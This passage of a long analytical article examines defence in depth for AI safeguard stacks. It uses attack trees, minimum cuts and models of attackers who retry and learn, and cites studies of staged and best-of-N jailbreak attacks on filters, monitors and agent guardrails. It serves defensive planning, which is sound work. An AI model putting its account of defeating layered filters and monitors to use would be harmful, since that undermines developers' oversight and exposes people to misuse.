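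For trees without shared steps, a program can build the front from the leaves up. Suppose moving the monitor to a different base model takes the developer 20 days, and a 10-day update to the filter blocks the separate attack on the filter but not the attack on the base model. Without the update, the attack on the filter has the pair (0, 40), meaning no days of defence and 40 hours of attack. With the update, the pair is (10, ∞), because the attack no longer works. At the AND node, adding the 30 hours for the attack on the monitor gives (0, 70) and (10, ∞). The attack on the base model has the pairs (0, 45) without the move and (20, ∞) with it.

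At the root, the program tries every combination, adding the developer's days and taking the branch with the lower attacker value. The results are (0, 45) with no defences, (10, 45) with the filter update, (20, 70) with the new base model and (30, ∞) with both. The program discards (10, 45) because it takes the developer 10 days and leaves the attacker's value at 45. The other three pairs form the Pareto front. Counting the shared preparation only once would lower the 70 to 60. The infinity means that no attack in the tree still works, but attacks outside the tree might.

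For graphs with shared steps, Copae and colleagues first convert the structure into a binary decision diagram, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that ends in success or failure for the attacker. Questions about which defences the defender has bought come before questions about which steps the attacker takes, because the attacker can react to the defences. No path repeats a question, so the attacker never pays twice for one step. The program then works backwards from the end. At each attack question, it keeps the cheaper of taking the step and skipping it. At each defence question, it keeps the pairs from both options, except any that another pair beats.

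Copae and colleagues tried both methods on a published example in which a thief can take a victim's money through a cash machine or online banking. A single phishing attack can obtain both the username and password for the online account. The costs have no units.

| Defender's budget | Attacker's cost, phishing counted twice | Attacker's cost, phishing counted once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 80 |
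| 20 | 90 | 90 |
| 30 | 150 | 90 |
| 50 | 165 | 140 |

A defender with a budget of 30 who counts phishing twice will expect the thief to need 150, when the correct figure is 90. The error also leads the defender to spend the 30 on a cover for the cash machine's keypad. The cover does nothing against the thief's cheapest attack, which is the online one, at 80. The better first purchase is text-message authentication for online banking, which costs only 20.

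They also timed the methods on randomly generated examples with up to 325 nodes. For the largest, the method for trees took about a thousandth of a second and the decision diagrams about 1,000 seconds. Checking every combination took close to 10,000 seconds for some examples with fewer than 50 nodes. Even the better methods are slow in the worst case. Copae and colleagues construct an example in which every added defence doubles the number of pairs on the Pareto front, so 30 defences would produce more than a billion pairs. But attack trees used in practice have a few dozen to several hundred nodes, so computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

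### Damage short of the goal

An attacker who never reaches the root can still do harm. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2023) therefore gives intermediate nodes a damage value and calculates the most damage an attacker can do on a given budget. In its factory example, a cyberattack that costs 1 unit does $200,000 of damage, while forcing a door and planting a bomb costs 5 units and does $310,000.

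An attack tree that counts partial success suits a stack whose monitor acts late. An attacker who spends 40 hours on the filter and ignores the monitor may collect some harmful answers before the developer closes the account. A tree that counts only complete success gives that attack no weight.

The problem is NP-complete even for trees without shared steps, so no known method is fast in every case. The algorithm is still quick in practice. For a sensor network that tracks giant pandas, with 22 possible attack steps, it took 0.044 seconds, while checking all of the roughly four million combinations took 34 hours. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga did not solve the case where steps can fail and branches can share steps.

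### Missing branches, invented numbers and static attackers

An attack tree contains only the attacks that somebody thought of. Schneier conceded this and advised analysts to pass their trees to other people, if necessary over several months. Shostack (2014), in the practitioner handbook *Threat Modeling*, asks "how do you know that you're done?" and imagines a safe whose designers didn't consider that someone might freeze the metal with liquid nitrogen and hit it with a hammer. An extra alternative can reduce the effort an attacker needs but never increase it, so if the other values are right, a missing alternative can only make the system look stronger than it is. An analyst who didn't know about the weakness in the shared base model would have estimated the example stack's strength at 70 hours.

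Vigo, Nielson and Nielson (2016) offer a partial remedy in *Discovering, Quantifying, and Displaying Attacks*: they generate the tree automatically from a formal description of the system. Their program works backwards from the attacker's target and finds every combination of security checks that would lead there. They applied it to NemID, then Denmark's national login system. The tree is complete only relative to the description, and the time needed to generate it grows exponentially in the worst case.

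Automatically generating attack trees seems unlikely to reveal the weaknesses inside an AI filter. A login system has a specification of what each check accepts, but the developer of a filter based on a language model learns what it accepts mainly by testing it. Automatic generation could still help find ways around the filter, because those depend on how the developer has connected the parts.

Shostack also complains that people use AND, OR and the order of steps inconsistently, which makes other people's trees slow to understand. Mantel and Probst (2019) consider the complaint about ambiguity out of date, because Mauw and Oostdijk and others have since given trees exact definitions. These definitions remove the ambiguity only if the analyst states which one applies. The right choice depends on the question being asked, as the example of the three doors shows.

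The numbers are often invented. Schneier's prices are illustrations, and Copae and colleagues chose the defence costs in the theft example themselves. For the panda network, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga converted 1-to-5 ratings of the chance of detection into success probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9. In *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering*, Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess (2018) argue that the usual safety calculations, which are based on fault probabilities, no longer make sense once attacks are included, because attack probabilities are of a different order of magnitude.

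The best reply is that a tree shows which numbers matter. In the stack example, the estimate for the filter could be anything above 25 hours, instead of 40, without changing the root. Beating the layers separately would still take more than 45 hours, even with the shared preparation counted once. The developer should therefore focus on measuring the attack on the base model. Analysts can also check whether their advice holds when the numbers change. When Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga ignored probabilities, three attacks on the panda network stood out: a leak by insiders and two ways of compromising the base station. When they included probabilities, only the insider leak was part of every optimal attack, so the case for guarding against it is the most robust. This reply supports using trees to decide what to fix first. It gives less support to a claim that a stack will withstand 45 hours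 of attack, because that claim is only as reliable as the estimate for the fastest branch.

Most of these calculations also assume that the attacker never changes plan. For the version in which steps can fail, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga explicitly assume that the attacker pays for all the chosen steps in advance, attempts them simultaneously and gets one try at each. The attacker in Copae and colleagues' method does respond to the defences, but knows the cost of every attack from the start. Analysts can partly compensate by adding counter-attacks and by recalculating when someone discovers a new weakness, as Schneier recommends.

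Recalculating keeps a tree up to date with what attackers in general can do, but it doesn't account for what a single attacker learns during an attack. If failed attempts on the filter reveal something about the base model it shares with the monitor, the time needed to defeat the monitor drops below 30 hours while the attacker is still spending the first 40 on the filter. Fixed leaf values cannot represent this change, so the analysis needs a model of attackers who learn between attempts.

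## Cheapest paths and minimum cuts

Even if attackers learned nothing along the way, a developer would still have to decide where to put the next layer. An attack tree lists the ways to reach a goal, but a network better shows layers that sit at different points on several routes. Its nodes are positions an attacker can hold, such as having an account, and its links are the steps between them. Each link records the effort that step takes. As in an attack tree that measures least total effort, the effort adds up along a path, and a rational attacker takes the path to the target with the lowest total, called the cheapest path.

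### Two routes into one model

Suppose a developer offers a model through a chat product and through a programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. In the chat product, an attacker has to get past a sign-up check (10 hours), an input filter (20 hours) and an output filter (30 hours). The API has only one filter, which takes 15 hours to get past. These numbers are invented.

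| Change | Chat route | API route | Cheapest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 hours | 15 hours | 15 hours |
| 100 hours more on the chat route | 160 | 15 | 15 |
| 100 hours more on the API route | 60 | 115 | 60 |
| A 100-hour layer where the routes meet | 160 | 115 | 115 |

Adding 100 hours to the chat route does not make the system harder to break, because an attacker can still get in through the API in 15 hours. A test of the chat stack alone, however, would now measure 160 hours. Adding the 100 hours to the API route instead wastes 55 of them, because the attacker switches to chat. Only a layer that the routes share, such as refusal training in the model itself, adds its full time whichever route the attacker takes.

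### Budget divided by the minimum cut

The table assumes that adding an hour to the attacker's work takes the defender the same effort everywhere, which is unlikely. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) gives each link an attack surface, w, which measures how hard the link is to defend. If the defence budget on a link is d, the attacker's cost to cross it is d/w. The paper compares this to blocking a hallway with bricks, since a wider hallway takes more bricks for a wall of the same height. If the budget is in days of work and the attacker's cost is in hours, w is the number of days the defender needs to add one hour.

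The defender divides a total budget B among the links, then the attacker sees the result and picks a path. If only one target is worth attacking, the defender wants to maximize the cost of the cheapest path to it. Fulkerson and Harding (1977) studied this kind of problem in operations research in *Maximizing the minimum source-sink path subject to a budget constraint*.

The answer depends on the minimum cut. A cut is a set of links that every path to the target has to cross, and its weight is the sum of their attack surfaces. If W is the weight of the lightest cut, then

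highest achievable cost of the cheapest path = B / W

The defender can reach this value by spending the whole budget B on the minimum cut, divided among its links in proportion to their attack surface. A link with attack surface w gets B × w/W, where W is the cut's total attack surface, so crossing it costs B/W. Every path crosses the cut at least once, so every path costs at least B/W.

We can see that no other allocation does better by treating each link as a pipe whose capacity is its attack surface. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the largest possible flow from start to target equals the capacity of the minimum cut. *Maximum Flows and Minimum Cuts*, a set of University of Illinois lecture notes, credits the theorem to a 1954 report by Ford and Fulkerson. The notes also reproduce a 1955 diagram of Soviet and Eastern European railways, in which a flow of 163,000 tons equals the capacity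 of a cut marked "The bottleneck".

A flow of W therefore fits through the network, and it divides into paths that each carry a share of it. If an attacker picks one of these paths at random, with probability equal to its share, the attacker crosses any given link with probability at most w/W, because no link carries more flow than its capacity w. Crossing the link costs d/w, so its expected cost is at most d/W. Over all links, the expected costs add up to at most B/W. The cheapest path costs no more than this average, so it costs at most B/W, whatever the defender does.

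In the two-route example, suppose the attack surfaces are 6 for the sign-up check, 4 for the input filter, 2 for the output filter and 3 for the API filter, and that the developer starts from nothing with 100 days to spend. A cut needs one link from each route, and the lightest is the output filter and the API filter, with a total weight of 5. The developer can therefore make the quickest attack take at most 100/5 = 20 hours, by spending 40 days on the output filter and 60 on the API filter.

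A layer where the routes meet isn't always the best place to spend the budget. If refusal training has an attack surface of 4, it is the new minimum cut and raises the figure to 25 hours. If its attack surface is 8, perhaps because it must handle every kind of request from both routes, the same 100 days would yield only 12.5 hours there, and the developer should stay with the two filters.

The formula also assumes that undefended routes are equally easy to attack. If the chat route already takes an attacker 60 hours and the API route takes 15, the next 135 days of defensive work should all go to the API filter, since it takes three days to add each of the 45 hours needed to match the chat route.

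### Why depth gains nothing on a single chain

On a single chain, such as the chat route by itself, the minimum cut is the link with the smallest attack surface. Spending all 100 days on the output filter forces the attacker to spend 50 hours, while dividing them equally among the three layers forces the attacker to spend about 31. If the layers all had the same attack surface, every division would give the same total. When the hours needed to get past each layer rise linearly with the days spent on it, spreading a fixed budget over many layers never delays the attacker more than spending it all on the link with the smallest attack surface, and it usually delays them less.

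The same holds when the measure is the attacker's chance of success. In *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs*, Abdallah, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2020) assume that each unit of budget spent on a link multiplies the attacker's chance of crossing it by about 0.37. The chance of completing a path then depends only on the total budget along it. They prove that, with one target and routes that are equally easy before any investment, dividing the whole budget equally over the links in a minimum cut is an optimal defense.

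This result undercuts the idea that a fixed budget goes further simply because it pays for more layers. It is about where to spend money, so it doesn't mean that existing layers are worthless. Adding layers needs some other justification, and there are several under different assumptions.

### When depth is worth paying for

One reason to divide a defense budget across layers is that attackers may profit before they reach the main target. In an example from Barth and colleagues, an attacker has to compromise a web server before reaching a database. The database is worth more, but the web server also has some value and a larger attack surface. They measure the attacker's return as reward divided by cost. If the defender divides the budget equally, the best return is 1. Spending everything on the web server raises it to 5, because the attacker can then continue to the database at no extra cost.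 Spending everything on the database makes the return unlimited, because the web server costs nothing to attack. All three results can be reproduced with a budget of 18, rewards of 1 for the web server and 9 for the database, and attack surfaces of 9 and 1 respectively.

The defender also may not know which target the attacker values. Barth and colleagues consider several targets that look identical, each behind its own link. If only one is valuable, a defender who divides the budget equally among ten links allows the attacker ten times the return that an informed defender would. They suggest responding to observed attacks by gradually moving budget towards the links that attackers use. The attacker's average profit then approaches what it would have been against the best fixed defence. The proof requires that the defender can move budget freely and survive many attacks, so it gives little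 assurance where one successful attack is catastrophic.

Uncertainty about where attacks start can also favour depth. In one example, an outer layer with an attack surface of 1 sits in front of an inner layer with an attack surface of 4, and the budget is 100 days. Nine in ten attackers start outside, while the tenth has a stolen staff account and faces only the inner layer. An attacker's chance of success halves with every 10 hours of work an attack requires.

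| Days on outer and inner layer | Cost from outside | Cost with a staff account | Average chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 100 hours | 0 hours | 10.1% |
| 0 and 100 | 25 | 25 | 17.7% |
| 50 and 50 | 62.5 | 12.5 | 5.4% |

The equal division roughly halves the risk compared with the better of the two concentrated defences. A developer who looked only at average attacker effort would miss this, because the average is highest, at 90 hours, when the inner layer gets nothing.

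A defender who doesn't know where an attack will start doesn't always need layers at every depth. *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts on Windows networks, where an attack often begins with whichever employee fell for a phishing email. In the paper's example, three possible entry accounts lead to one shared node, from which two routes lead to the administrator account. The defender can block two links. A method that picks the most useful single link each time blocks two of the entrances, which leaves the attacker a 29 percent chance of success if each step works 95 percent of the time. Blocking the two links after the shared node stops every attack, but the method misses this defence because blocking either of those links alone achieves almost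 nothing.

Diminishing returns are the most general reason to use several layers. Barth and colleagues justify their assumption of linear costs by saying that people find vulnerabilities in a given piece of software at a roughly constant rate. An AI filter probably behaves differently, because continuing to tighten it blocks more and more harmless requests.

In an example from Abdallah and colleagues, the best allocation depends on how returns scale with spending. Their network has an entry link, two parallel branches of two links each, and an exit link. With linear returns, the whole budget belongs on the entry link or the exit link, because money spent on one branch does nothing for the other. Suppose instead that the cost of crossing a link is the square root of the budget spent on it, and that the total budget is 36. Spending everything on the entry link gives a path cost of 6, and splitting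 it evenly between the entry and exit links gives 8.5. The best allocation puts 12 on the entry link, 12 on the exit link, and 3 on each of the four branch links, for a path cost of 10.4.

In the paper, though, the diminishing returns are an illusion that comes from how people misjudge probabilities, and a defender who acts on it ends up less safe. If returns are actually linear, the allocation that looks best under the square-root rule protects each path with only 30 units of budget instead of 36. A developer should therefore check that the returns on existing layers are falling before paying for depth on these grounds.

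Using several layers also protects against one of them proving worthless. Suppose two layers have equal attack surfaces and each has a 10 percent chance of containing a flaw that lets attackers through without effort. If the flaws are independent, splitting the budget between the layers demands the same average effort from attackers as spending it all on one, but the chance that they get through without effort drops from 10 percent to 1 percent. For a developer worried about a single disastrous failure, this may be the best reason to add a second layer. The benefit disappears if both layers have the same flaw.

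### One control for several components

So far each layer has protected one link. *Assessing Cyber-Physical Security in Industrial Control Systems* (Barrère, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) studies plants where one fence or alarm protects several components. In a small example, an attacker can stop a machine by disabling two sensors behind the same fence. Getting past the fence costs 3, and getting past an alarm on one of the sensors costs another 2. The attacker only has to get past the fence once, so the total cost is 3 + 2 = 5. An analyst who scored each sensor separately would count the fence twice and get 8.

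The larger case is a water network in which a pump fills a distant tank. The cheapest attack gets past the fence, lock and patrol around a controller at the tank, and costs 6. Adding backup sensors and software raises the cost to 15. Two of the backup programs add nothing because they are behind the same fence, lock and patrol as the original. The extra 9 comes from the fence and secure lock around a sensor at the pump. The costs are products of 1-to-3 ratings for skill, tools and time, so the comparison shows which backups help but not how many more hours an attacker would need.

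Whether sharing a control helps the defender depends on how the components are connected. A single filter can protect both the chat route and the API, and an attacker who gets past it on one route gains nothing more by getting past it on the other, since one route is enough. Sharing between layers on the same route helps the attacker, as with the filter and monitor built on the same base model.

Shared controls and steps that the attacker must complete together also complicate the search for the cheapest attack. Ordinary minimum-cut algorithms are fast, but they can miss requirements such as "disable both sensors", which make the problem NP-complete. Barrère and colleagues nevertheless solved examples with thousands of components in seconds, using a general-purpose program for logical constraints. Choosing which links to block outright is hard for the defender too, even when all attacks start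 in one place. Guo and colleagues get round this by exploiting the tree-like shape of typical company networks, and handle examples with almost 6,000 nodes. If the defender can instead divide a budget finely, the simple formula B/W applies.

### Layered trees and the attacker's budget

In *The complexity of cyber attacks in a new layered-security model*, Agnarsson, Greenlaw and Kantabutra (2018) study how much an attacker with a fixed budget can collect from a system of nested containers. Each container has a cost to break into and a prize inside, and the attacker must open the outer container before the one within it. The attacker wins by collecting prizes worth more than a "game-over" total.

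Deciding whether this is possible is NP-complete. Even without nesting, the attacker faces the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit within a limit. But this difficulty gives defenders little protection. If the effort each container requires is a whole number, the number of steps needed to solve the problem grows with the number of containers times the square of the attacker's budget. With 100 containers and a budget of 1,000 hours, that is about 100 million steps, which a computer can do quickly. If every container requires the same effort, the problem is easy at any size. In general, a fast method can get as close to the best attack as the attacker likes.

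A companion paper, *The structure and topology of rooted weighted trees modeling layered cyber-security systems* (Agnarsson, Greenlaw and Kantabutra, 2018), lets the defender choose where to put a given set of locks and prizes. It confirms part of the usual intuition. If the stronger locks are further out and the bigger prizes further in, no swap between neighbouring positions improves the system. A defender can find such an arrangement quickly by sorting the locks and prizes.

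However, it may not be the best arrangement against every attacker. For example, a building might have an outer room with an inner room behind it, and a separate third room. The locks take 1, 3 and 3 hours to open, and the prizes are worth 1, 1 and 5. To give nothing to an attacker with one hour, the defender must put the 1-hour lock on the inner room. An attacker with four hours can then take at least 5, wherever the prizes are. Against that attacker, the defender should put the 1-hour lock on the separate room and the prize of 5 in the inner room, which limits the loss to 2. Agnarsson and colleagues prove that only two shapes, a single chain and a set of containers with no nesting, guarantee an arrangement that is best for every budget, whatever the locks and prizes. With any other shape, the defender may have to decide which attackers to plan for.

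### Chance, detection and transferable skill

Assigning each link a fixed cost ignores the chance that an attempt fails. After several failures, a system may lock the attacker out, and the attacker can then try another route. *Security Games with Layered Defenses* (Ling, Černý and colleagues, 2026) shows that a defence designed without considering such switches can be arbitrarily worse than one that anticipates them.

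Tan, Chin and Ling (2026), in *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers*, give an example in which the attacker can take a route that is sure to work and needs 2.5 units of time, or spend 1 unit on a step that opens twenty options. Each option takes 0.1 units, works 10 percent of the time and can be tried only once. An attack that takes time T is worth e^(−T) to the attacker, so the sure route is worth 0.0821. The attacker does better by completing the opening step once and then trying the options one after another, which makes the attack worth 0.1769, more than twice as much. An analyst who draws the twenty options as separate paths, each with its own copy of the opening step, will wrongly conclude that the sure route is best. Tan and colleagues compute the attacker's best plan quickly for networks built only from sequences and alternatives. Adding parallel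 steps that are all necessary makes the problem NP-hard, at least when the numbers can be large.

Detection can also change which path an attacker takes, because an attacker who fears losing an account may prefer a slow, unmonitored route to a fast, monitored one.

Skills that carry over from one link to the next are as hard to represent with fixed link values as with fixed leaf values in an attack tree. If beating the input filter teaches the attacker half of what it takes to beat the output filter, the chat route takes 45 hours instead of 60. An analyst can draw a separate copy of each node for every combination of skills the attacker might have, but ten skills require 1,024 copies of each node. Carry-over also weakens the case for depth, since an attacker who has beaten the first layer needs less effort to beat a similar second layer than its test result suggests.

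## Models of attackers who try many times and learn

An analyst can count the attacker's attempts and let the attacker keep whatever worked, instead of giving each link a fixed cost. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) builds such a model in stages, starting with attackers who learn nothing and then adding memory, detection and repair. The paper is about computer networks that face large numbers of AI attackers, but its equations apply to any stack of safeguards.

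### A thousand attempts or thirty

Suppose a stack has n independent layers, each with miss rate p. A blind attempt gets past all of them with probability pⁿ. The chance that at least one of N such attempts succeeds is

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N

Lohn calls this strategy blockade, because the defender needs at least one layer to stop each attempt. With three layers that each miss 10 percent of attempts, one in 1,000 gets through, so the attacker needs 1,000 attempts on average. Each additional layer of the same quality multiplies that number by ten.

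Even weak layers can therefore withstand many blind attempts. In one of Lohn's examples, ten layers that each miss 43 percent of attacks keep the chance of a breach at about 0.1 percent over five attempts, and 27 such layers would do the same over five million.

If a layer stays beaten once the attacker has found a way past it, the attacker fails (1 − p)/p times on average at each layer, or n(1 − p)/p times in all. For the same three layers, that is an average of 27 failures before success on the 28th attempt, or on the 30th if getting past each layer takes a separate attempt. Each further layer adds about ten attempts instead of multiplying the total by ten.

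Which case applies depends mainly on whether the attacker can tell which layer stopped an attempt. An attacker who can tell when the first layer is beaten, but can't tell the other two apart, fails about 108 times on average, 9 at the first layer and 99 at the other two together. The attacker must also be able to keep a successful method while changing the rest of the attempt. This isn't guaranteed with AI filters, since rewording a request to get past one filter may make another block it. *STACK* (2025), a study of attacks on AI safeguard pipelines, concludes that developers can prevent one kind of staged attack by hiding which component blocked a request.

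In *FORK*, Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) measured how much an attacker gains when a guardrail explains its rejections. The guardrail was a model that approves or rejects each action an AI agent proposes, and the attacker could read its messages. The attacker succeeded within five attempts in 30.3 percent of scenarios when the guardrail gave a fixed refusal, and in 39.3 percent when it explained its rejections. The explanations may not account for the whole difference, because attack success also rose from 1.2 to 2.7 percent on a benchmark whose attacks never responded to the messages. The test had only one guardrail, so it doesn't measure the value to an attacker of knowing which layer acted.

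Refusing without explanation also hurts legitimate users, because they can't tell what to fix. After Man and colleagues trained the guardrail's instructions against an attacker who read every message, attacks succeeded 31.1 percent of the time, close to the rate with fixed refusals. The agent completed 68.4 percent of legitimate tasks while under attack, compared with 58.6 percent with fixed refusals.

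A developer can also give the attacker false feedback. Automated attacks often use a model as a judge to pick out attempts that seem to have worked, and the attacker checks a few of them by hand. In *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, Soosahabi and Namsani (2026) calculate that ordinary refusals can let the attacker's success rate approach 100 percent as attempts accumulate, because the judge easily recognises refusals. If the system instead answers detected attacks with harmless text that looks like a success, the success rate stays below a limit however long the attacker continues.

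Suppose the attacker has time to check ten candidates. If half of all candidates are real successes, the attacker has a 99.9 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 1 percent are real, the chance is under 10 percent. The method fails when the attacker can check every attempt with little effort. It also gives harmless users whom the detector flags by mistake a misleading answer instead of a clear refusal.

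### Banning attackers and repairing layers

Learning becomes riskier if the developer also watches for failed attempts. Suppose the developer notices 5 percent of failures and bans the account each time. The attacker's 27 failures against the three-layer stack then lead to an average of 1.35 bans. If a new account takes ten hours to set up and the attacker remembers everything learned before each ban, the bans add 13.5 hours on average.

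*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes an evaluation in which one group of testers measures the time needed to get around bans and another measures the time needed to evade the other safeguards. The developer then adds the two times. Bans alone therefore add to the time an attacker needs rather than multiplying it.

The layers' protection multiplies again if the developer repairs the layers an attacker has beaten. Lohn assumes that catching an attacker reveals which layers those are, so the developer can fix them all and the attacker has to start over. The attacker then needs to beat every layer without getting caught along the way. If each attempt beats a layer with probability p and the developer notices a share d of failed attempts, the chance of beating one layer before getting caught is p / (p + (1 − p)d). When p is 10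 percent and d is 5 percent, this is 69 percent. The chance of beating every layer is then 33 percent for three layers, 11 percent for six and 3.5 percent for nine.

Lohn gets a simpler formula by treating every attacker as failing exactly the average number of times. An attacker then completes a run unnoticed with a probability of about e^(−nd/p). For the chance of a breach to be small, the defender needs

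nd/p − ln(number of attackers) > 1

The left side should be well above 1, because at exactly 1 the formula still implies about a 31 percent chance of a breach. An attacker who returns after a ban counts as a new attacker.

In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers that each take an average of 20 attempts to beat, and the defender notices 5 percent of attempts. The left side is 15 − 11.5 = 3.5, and Lohn puts the chance of at least one breach below 5 percent.

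This is far too optimistic, because the outcome with 100,000 attackers depends mostly on the lucky ones, who beat each layer in a few attempts and so give the defender few chances to notice them. If the number of attempts needed to beat a layer varies at random, as in Lohn's description of a single layer, each attacker has about a 1 in 22,400 chance of beating all 15 layers unnoticed. The 100,000 attackers would then achieve four or five breaches on average, with a 99 percent chance of at least one.

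| Stack facing 100,000 attackers | Chance of a breach if every attacker needs the average number of attempts | Chance of a breach if the number varies |
|---|---|---|
| 15 layers, 20 attempts per layer, 5% detection | 4.4% | 99% |
| Same, with 10% detection | 0.000001% | 1.2% |
| Same, with 40 attempts per layer | 0.000001% | 0.9% |
| Same, with 30 layers | 0.000002% | 0.02% |

Lohn's broader conclusion still holds after the correction. Getting the risk below 5 percent takes 22 layers instead of 15, but ten times as many attackers would still require only three or four more. The correction does change what a defender should improve. Doubling the layers, the detection rate or the attempts per layer has the same effect in Lohn's condition, but doubling the layers helps most once luck is included, provided the attacker has to learn each new layer from scratch.

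### The delay strategy

If the defender can find and remove attackers quickly enough, no layer has to hold permanently. Lohn calls this strategy "delay". If the defender notices attackers at a rate λ and each layer takes a time τ to beat, an attacker gets through n layers unnoticed with probability e^(−λτn). The product λτ is the time to beat a layer divided by the average time to notice the attacker.

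When the two times are equal, 21 layers keep the chance of a breach below 0.1 percent against a million attackers, and 35 layers do the same against a trillion. Doubling the number of attackers therefore requires only about one more layer. But if the defender takes twice as long to notice each attacker, more than 25 of the million get through 21 layers, and restoring the original protection takes 42. These figures assume that every attacker takes the same time per layer, so they are optimistic for the same reason as the 15-layer example.

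If AI speeds up attackers and defenders equally, their relative speed doesn't change. Attackers can make more attempts in a given period, but a few extra layers make up for that. A change in relative speed matters much more. Lohn points out that defenders can slow some processes, for example by requiring human approval for risky actions, and that attackers often move slowly to avoid setting off alerts.

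*Defense in Depth: The Basics of Blockade and Delay* (Lohn, 2019) gives a simpler rule for a single attacker when the defender can see which layers are broken. The defender needs more layers than the attacker can break in the time the defender takes to find and repair one. If the attacker breaks one layer a day and the defender takes ten days to find and repair one, eleven layers are enough.

Delaying an attacker achieves much less if nobody then removes them. *Perry* (2025), a set of experiments with deception in computer networks, found that fixed deceptions slowed many attackers but did not stop them from reaching critical machines. Deceptions that responded to events in the network let defenders identify and remove attackers, and stopped many kinds of attack.

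### An attacker who chooses how hard to try

The attackers in Lohn's models keep attacking whatever their chances of success, but in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026), the attacker can decide that an attack isn't worth the effort. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a plan and the other sees it before responding. Here the defender chooses how fast to find weaknesses (a discovery rate m) and how fast to repair the system after a break-in (a repair rate μ). The attacker then chooses how much effort to spend searching.

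Both sides race to find a weakness. With effort a and productivity r, the attacker wins with probability ra/(ra + m), and the break-in then lasts 1/μ on average. The attacker gains v for each unit of time it lasts and pays c for each unit of effort. The attacker's best choice is not to search at all if

m × μ ≥ vr/c

Below this threshold, the chance of a break-in is 1 − √(mμc/(vr)). In the paper's main example, v is 4 and every other parameter is 1, so the attacker succeeds half the time. Quadrupling either discovery or repair, or doubling both, would deter the attack completely.

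A defender who only wants to deter attacks can choose between discovery and repair on cost alone. Repair has an additional advantage when deterrence is too expensive and attacks continue. More discovery makes break-ins rarer, while faster repair makes them shorter and less profitable to attempt. In the example, a small increase in the repair rate reduces the expected loss three times as much as an equal increase in the discovery rate, so repair is the better purchase at first unless it costs more than three times as much. Its advantage shrinks as the defender gets closer to deterrence or as repair becomes fast relative to discovery.

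Majumdar and Chavan test this in a numerical experiment where repair costs twice as much per unit as discovery. When attacks are very cheap, the best plan spends all the new money on repair. Compared with a defender who can buy only discovery, this reduces the expected time under compromise from 0.79 to 0.30 units and the defender's total cost, including losses, from 6.57 to 4.10. When attacks cost twice as much, both defenders face a 58 percent chance of a break-in, but the one who can also buy repair reduces the expected time under compromise from 0.58 to 0.25.

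The numbers are illustrative, and the case for repair assumes that harm grows over time. If a single answer does the damage, the developer has to rely on discovery and the layers.

### Unequal chances, shared methods and unreliable repairs

All the blockade results assume that the layers fail independently. If correlated failures raise the chance that all three layers miss an attack from 0.1 to 1 percent, a blind attacker needs 100 attempts instead of 1,000.

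Lohn also gives every layer the same miss rate, which is a cautious assumption if the average is right. A learning attacker fails an average of 98 times before getting past two layers that each miss 2 percent of attacks, compared with 131 times if the layers miss 1 and 3 percent.

Differences between *requests* matter more. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that a 1 percent chance per attempt becomes about 60 percent after 90 independent attempts, but that this needn't hold when requests differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all requests have a 2 percent chance per attempt and the other half never work. The average chance is still 1 percent, but 90 attempts now succeed on about 84 percent of the vulnerable half and 42 percent of all requests, instead of 60 percent of each.

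Single-attempt tests can rank attacks wrongly when attackers retry. Feng, Liu and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), and the one that did worse on a single attempt was ahead by the fifteenth. They modelled the variation between requests and used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the exact shape of the curve they assume.

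Repeated attempts at the same request are also not always fully independent. In one test, *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) found that they were close to independent overall, but an attacker who re-sent the same prompt succeeded within ten attempts 93.6 percent of the time. If the attempts had been independent, that rate would have been above 99 percent.

Sharing between attackers is a bigger threat to Lohn's results. Lohn assumes that attackers keep their methods to themselves because defenders might be listening, but Clymer and colleagues expect people to find and share ways past the safeguards, including people who don't intend to misuse them. If 27 attackers pool what they learn, each needs to fail only once on average to beat the three-layer stack. In Lohn's 2019 model, where a layer that one attacker breaks is broken for everyone, the number of layers needed grows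 in proportion to the number of attackers. With ten attackers, the defender in the earlier example needs more than 100 layers instead of ten. Quickly fixing a weakness after catching one attacker limits the damage, because it also stops everyone else who was using that weakness. Lohn's learning model leaves out this benefit.

Repairs must also work and last. Majumdar and Chavan prove that a defender will eventually block every attack in a fixed, finite set if each remaining attack always has some minimum chance of being found, every repair works, and no later update undoes a repair. With a million possible attacks and a 1 percent chance of finding each one per round, about 1,850 rounds give 99 percent confidence that none remain. If only half the repairs work, reaching the same confidence takes twice as many rounds. If new capabilities keep adding attacks, the defender may eventually block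 each one but never have them all blocked at once. Further training of an AI model can also weaken existing protections, so the developer has to retest old repairs after every update.

Safeguards must be repaired faster when the harm takes less time to carry out. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a method that defeats all of an AI assistant's safeguards. With their example settings, risk took three months to pass the acceptable threshold, so a one-month deadline for repairs was enough. They acknowledge that a month would be too slow if the method let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

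## Tests of layered computer-security products, and breach records

Nearly all of these models require an estimate of how often layers fail together, which theory can't supply. Computer security is a good place to look for one, because companies have stacked firewalls, antivirus programs and spam filters for decades. Some researchers have sent the same attacks to many products and counted the attacks that more than one missed. Others have examined whether organisations with many safeguards suffer more or fewer break-ins than organisations with few.

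### Shared misses among 37 products

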